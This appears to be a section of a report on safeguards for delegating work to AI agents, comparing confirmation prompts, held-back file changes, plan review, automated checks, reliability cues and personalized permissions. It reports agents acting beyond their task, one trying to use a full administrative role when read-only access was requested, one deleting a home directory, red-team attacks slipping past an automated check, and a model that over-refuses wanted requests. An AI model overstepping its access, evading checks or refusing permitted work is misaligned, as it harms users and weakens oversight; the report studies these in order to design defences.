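With the weak check, nearly all the mistakes get through, so the number of harmful actions a user faces depends largely on how much she delegates. The heavy user has about five more than the light user. With the strong check, she still has four times as many, but the difference is less than one action. She also has fewer than the light user has with the weak check. To get the same result with the weak check, she would have to cut her delegation from 80% to about 10%.

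In the same calculation, a default that raised the light user's delegation from 20% to 50% would increase her harmful actions from 1.7 to 4.3 with the weak check, but only from 0.2 to 0.6 with the strong one.

The 1% is invented for illustration, and the catch rates come from one experiment with planted commands, so they may not apply to a subtle mix-up between two accounts. The calculation also leaves out the users' own mistakes. If users made a harmful mistake in 1% of the tasks they did by hand, and nobody caught them, the totals with the weak check would be 9.7 for the light user and 8.9 for the heavy user. The figures are therefore useful for comparing safeguards but not for deciding how much to delegate.

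### What each safeguard assumes about users

Each kind of safeguard relies on users to do something different.

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming every action | She reads every prompt | She gets tired of them |
| Confirming only irreversible actions | She pays attention when prompts are rare | The software misjudges what is irreversible |
| Holding or undoing changes | She notices a mistake in time | Nobody can take back a leak or a sent email |
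| Reviewing plans | She can find a fault in a plan | The agent carries out a good plan badly |
| Automated checks | Her request makes clear what she wants | The check misses a harmful action |
| Cues about reliability | She delegates less when she learns that the agent is weak | A good score makes her careless |
| Permissions fitted to the person | Her choices are a good guide to what is safe | The system copies her mistakes |

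Asking users to confirm every action can work if there are few actions and the prompts are clear. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the task. When a model reviewed each action instead, it blocked about 54%, so attentive people did roughly as well as the automated check.

If users had to confirm only irreversible actions, they would see far fewer prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions on its public API are irreversible, and at that rate a user would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, and that users be asked for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

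Fewer prompts do not guarantee closer attention, though. The people in Yan's experiment who wrote their own standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that ran, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules also did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. Eleven prompts in 18 actions is still a lot, so people might react differently to a rare warning.

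The software also has to recognize irreversible actions. In one report about agents and files, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which "~" stands for in a command. A confirmation step that covered only deletions would miss leaked secrets, which made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the collection that includes this case.

### Holding changes back

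Another approach lets the agent work but delays the consequences. The researchers who collected the file reports built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and they interrupted the user less.

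This relieves the user of some of the burden, but the last three cases depend on her final review. Participants who looked for planted defects in an agent's code resolved only 39% of them, so she may well approve damaging changes. YoloFS also cannot hold back an email or a payment, because these take effect outside the file system.

Okta deactivates and deletes accounts in separate steps, which suggests a simple safeguard that depends less on review. A company could let an agent deactivate accounts but have a person delete them a week later. If the agent deactivated the wrong Bob Martin, the new manager would soon complain that he could not sign in. The company would learn of the mistake in time to correct it, even if the administrator never read an approval prompt.

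### Plans and automated checks

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that plan review moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where the company finds that users most want to exercise judgment. Users can edit the plan before the agent acts and still step in later. This suits long tasks, where dozens of separate prompts would be tiring.

But users who want to judge a plan may not be able to find its faults. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people usually trusted flawed plans. A sound plan can also lead to a bad action. The administrator would be right to approve "Delete the old test account", but the plan does not specify which account the agent will choose. For deletions, a plan would have to specify the exact record, or the agent would need a second check just before acting.

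An automated check depends much less on the user's attention. It can also reduce differences in protection that users have created through their own permission settings. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Auto mode sets aside any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, so a user who once allowed every Python program gets much the same protection as one who did not. It is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

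In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch because the request was specific. A vaguer request, such as "sort out my billing access", would have given it less to compare with the action.

A gap in an automated check affects everyone who relies on it. Apollo Research built attacks to get past auto mode, and 12% succeeded at first, then 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary mistakes, so the figures do not describe normal use.

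According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most ways to reduce prompts to the user either let the agent do more without asking or depend on a correctly configured sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work. The exception, a design from published research, screens each action for risk and interrupts the user only when necessary. As of May 2026, none of the commercial products surveyed had adopted it.

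### Telling users how reliable the agent is

Users might make better choices if they knew what an agent was good at. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes telling them, using data from Chatbot Arena. On this website, people compare two language models' answers and pick the better one or declare a tie.

Gu sorted the requests into 30 groups by meaning and calculated two figures for each group:

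win rate = comparisons a model won / comparisons it took part in

tie rate = tied comparisons / all comparisons in the group

The system would show the user which group her request belongs to and let her correct the grouping. It would then choose the model with the highest win rate and explain why. If the tie rate exceeded a set limit, it would take extra care, for example by asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

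These cues help only if people delegate based on how reliable they think the agent is. Someone who hands over everything out of habit may ignore them. Gu did not test the system with users, and warns that a high score could make people rely on a model too much.

The figures are also a poor measure of risk. A model can win 60% of its comparisons without succeeding in 60% of its tasks, since it may have beaten weak opponents or given the less bad of two wrong answers. A tie may mean that both models did well on an easy request. A model that writes excellent advice about managing accounts may still delete the wrong account when it carries out the task itself.

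Knowing the group added little even to predictions about the comparisons themselves. It raised the accuracy of predicting their outcomes from 54.1% to 54.8% and reduced the typical error in predicting a request's difficulty on a ten-point scale from about 1.60 to 1.57 points. Cues based on an agent's record of completed and failed actions would probably be more useful for deciding what to delegate.

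### Permissions fitted to the person

If people differ so much, software could learn what each person would allow. Two studies from November 2025 tested this idea for access to personal data, which is related to delegation but does not involve deleting or changing anything.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US 20 questions each about letting an imaginary assistant share data, such as passport details with a travel service. Answers depended on both the person and the task. Almost half of the participants allowed sharing at similar rates across areas of life, but the share of "always" answers ranged from 22% for finance to 56% for entertainment.

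The researchers then used a language model to predict people's answers from their earlier choices and from recommendations based on people who had chosen similarly. The model was right 85.1% of the time. Guessing "always share" every time would have been right for about 69% of the test answers. Without the person's earlier choices, the model's accuracy was only 66.9%. Its confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only about a quarter of requests.

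The test also left out uncertain answers. Participants could choose "always", "never", or a one-time yes or no, and more than half of their answers were one-time. The 85.1% therefore applies only to requests on which people had already made up their minds. In Yan's experiment, too, people chose "ask" for most of their rules. Many people seem to have no fixed preference that software could learn.

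A system can correctly predict what a user would choose even when that choice is unsafe. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that participants shared too much far more often than too little. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it 78% of the time. A system that learned from such choices would repeat them without asking the user.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), 307 people described their privacy preferences in their own words and made 14,682 decisions about phone apps, such as whether a game may use the microphone. Two language models then made the same decisions with and without each person's statement.

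| Measure | GPT-4o without the statement | GPT-4o with it | Mistral without the statement | Mistral with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Allowed what the user had refused, all requests | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |

Personal statements improved agreement slightly on average and made both models less likely to allow something the user had refused. But the effect varied widely, with agreement rising by up to 55 percentage points for some people and falling by up to 33 for others. Some participants had written strict statements and then allowed most requests, or the reverse.

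The results were less reassuring for requests made without a good reason, such as those unrelated to what the app does. Users refused only 55% of these. On such requests, the Mistral model allowed what the user had rightly refused 4.4% of the time without the statement and 8.8% with it. This measure leaves out cases where the user and the model both wrongly allowed access, because these count as agreement, so closer agreement can mean less safety.

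After reading GPT-4o's explanation, people accepted its decision over their own about 60% of the time when it had been stricter than they were, but only 27% of the time when it had been more permissive. They may simply have found the explanation persuasive, but the result still suggests that many users would tolerate a system that leans toward caution.

Groschupp and colleagues also tried leaving uncertain decisions to the user. When GPT-4o had to be completely confident to allow a request but could refuse with much less confidence, it decided 64% of requests itself and never allowed one that the user had refused. But 30% of its decisions were refusals of requests the user would have allowed. An agent that refused so many wanted actions would be very annoying, and users might switch the system off.

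Matching the strength of the check to the user could also make the gap in the two-user calculation much wider. Suppose the heavy user is also permissive and gets the check that catches 13.6% of mistakes, while the cautious light user gets the one that catches 89%. The heavy user would then have about 31 times as many harmful actions as the light user, instead of four times.

It would be safer to set a minimum level of protection for everyone, which users could raise but not lower to suit their preferences. They could still choose how much to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues suggest separate settings for how much of a task the agent carries out, how closely the user works with it, how far it leads and who keeps final authority. One administrator could then delegate nearly all her account work and another almost none, but both would have the same one-week delay before a deletion.
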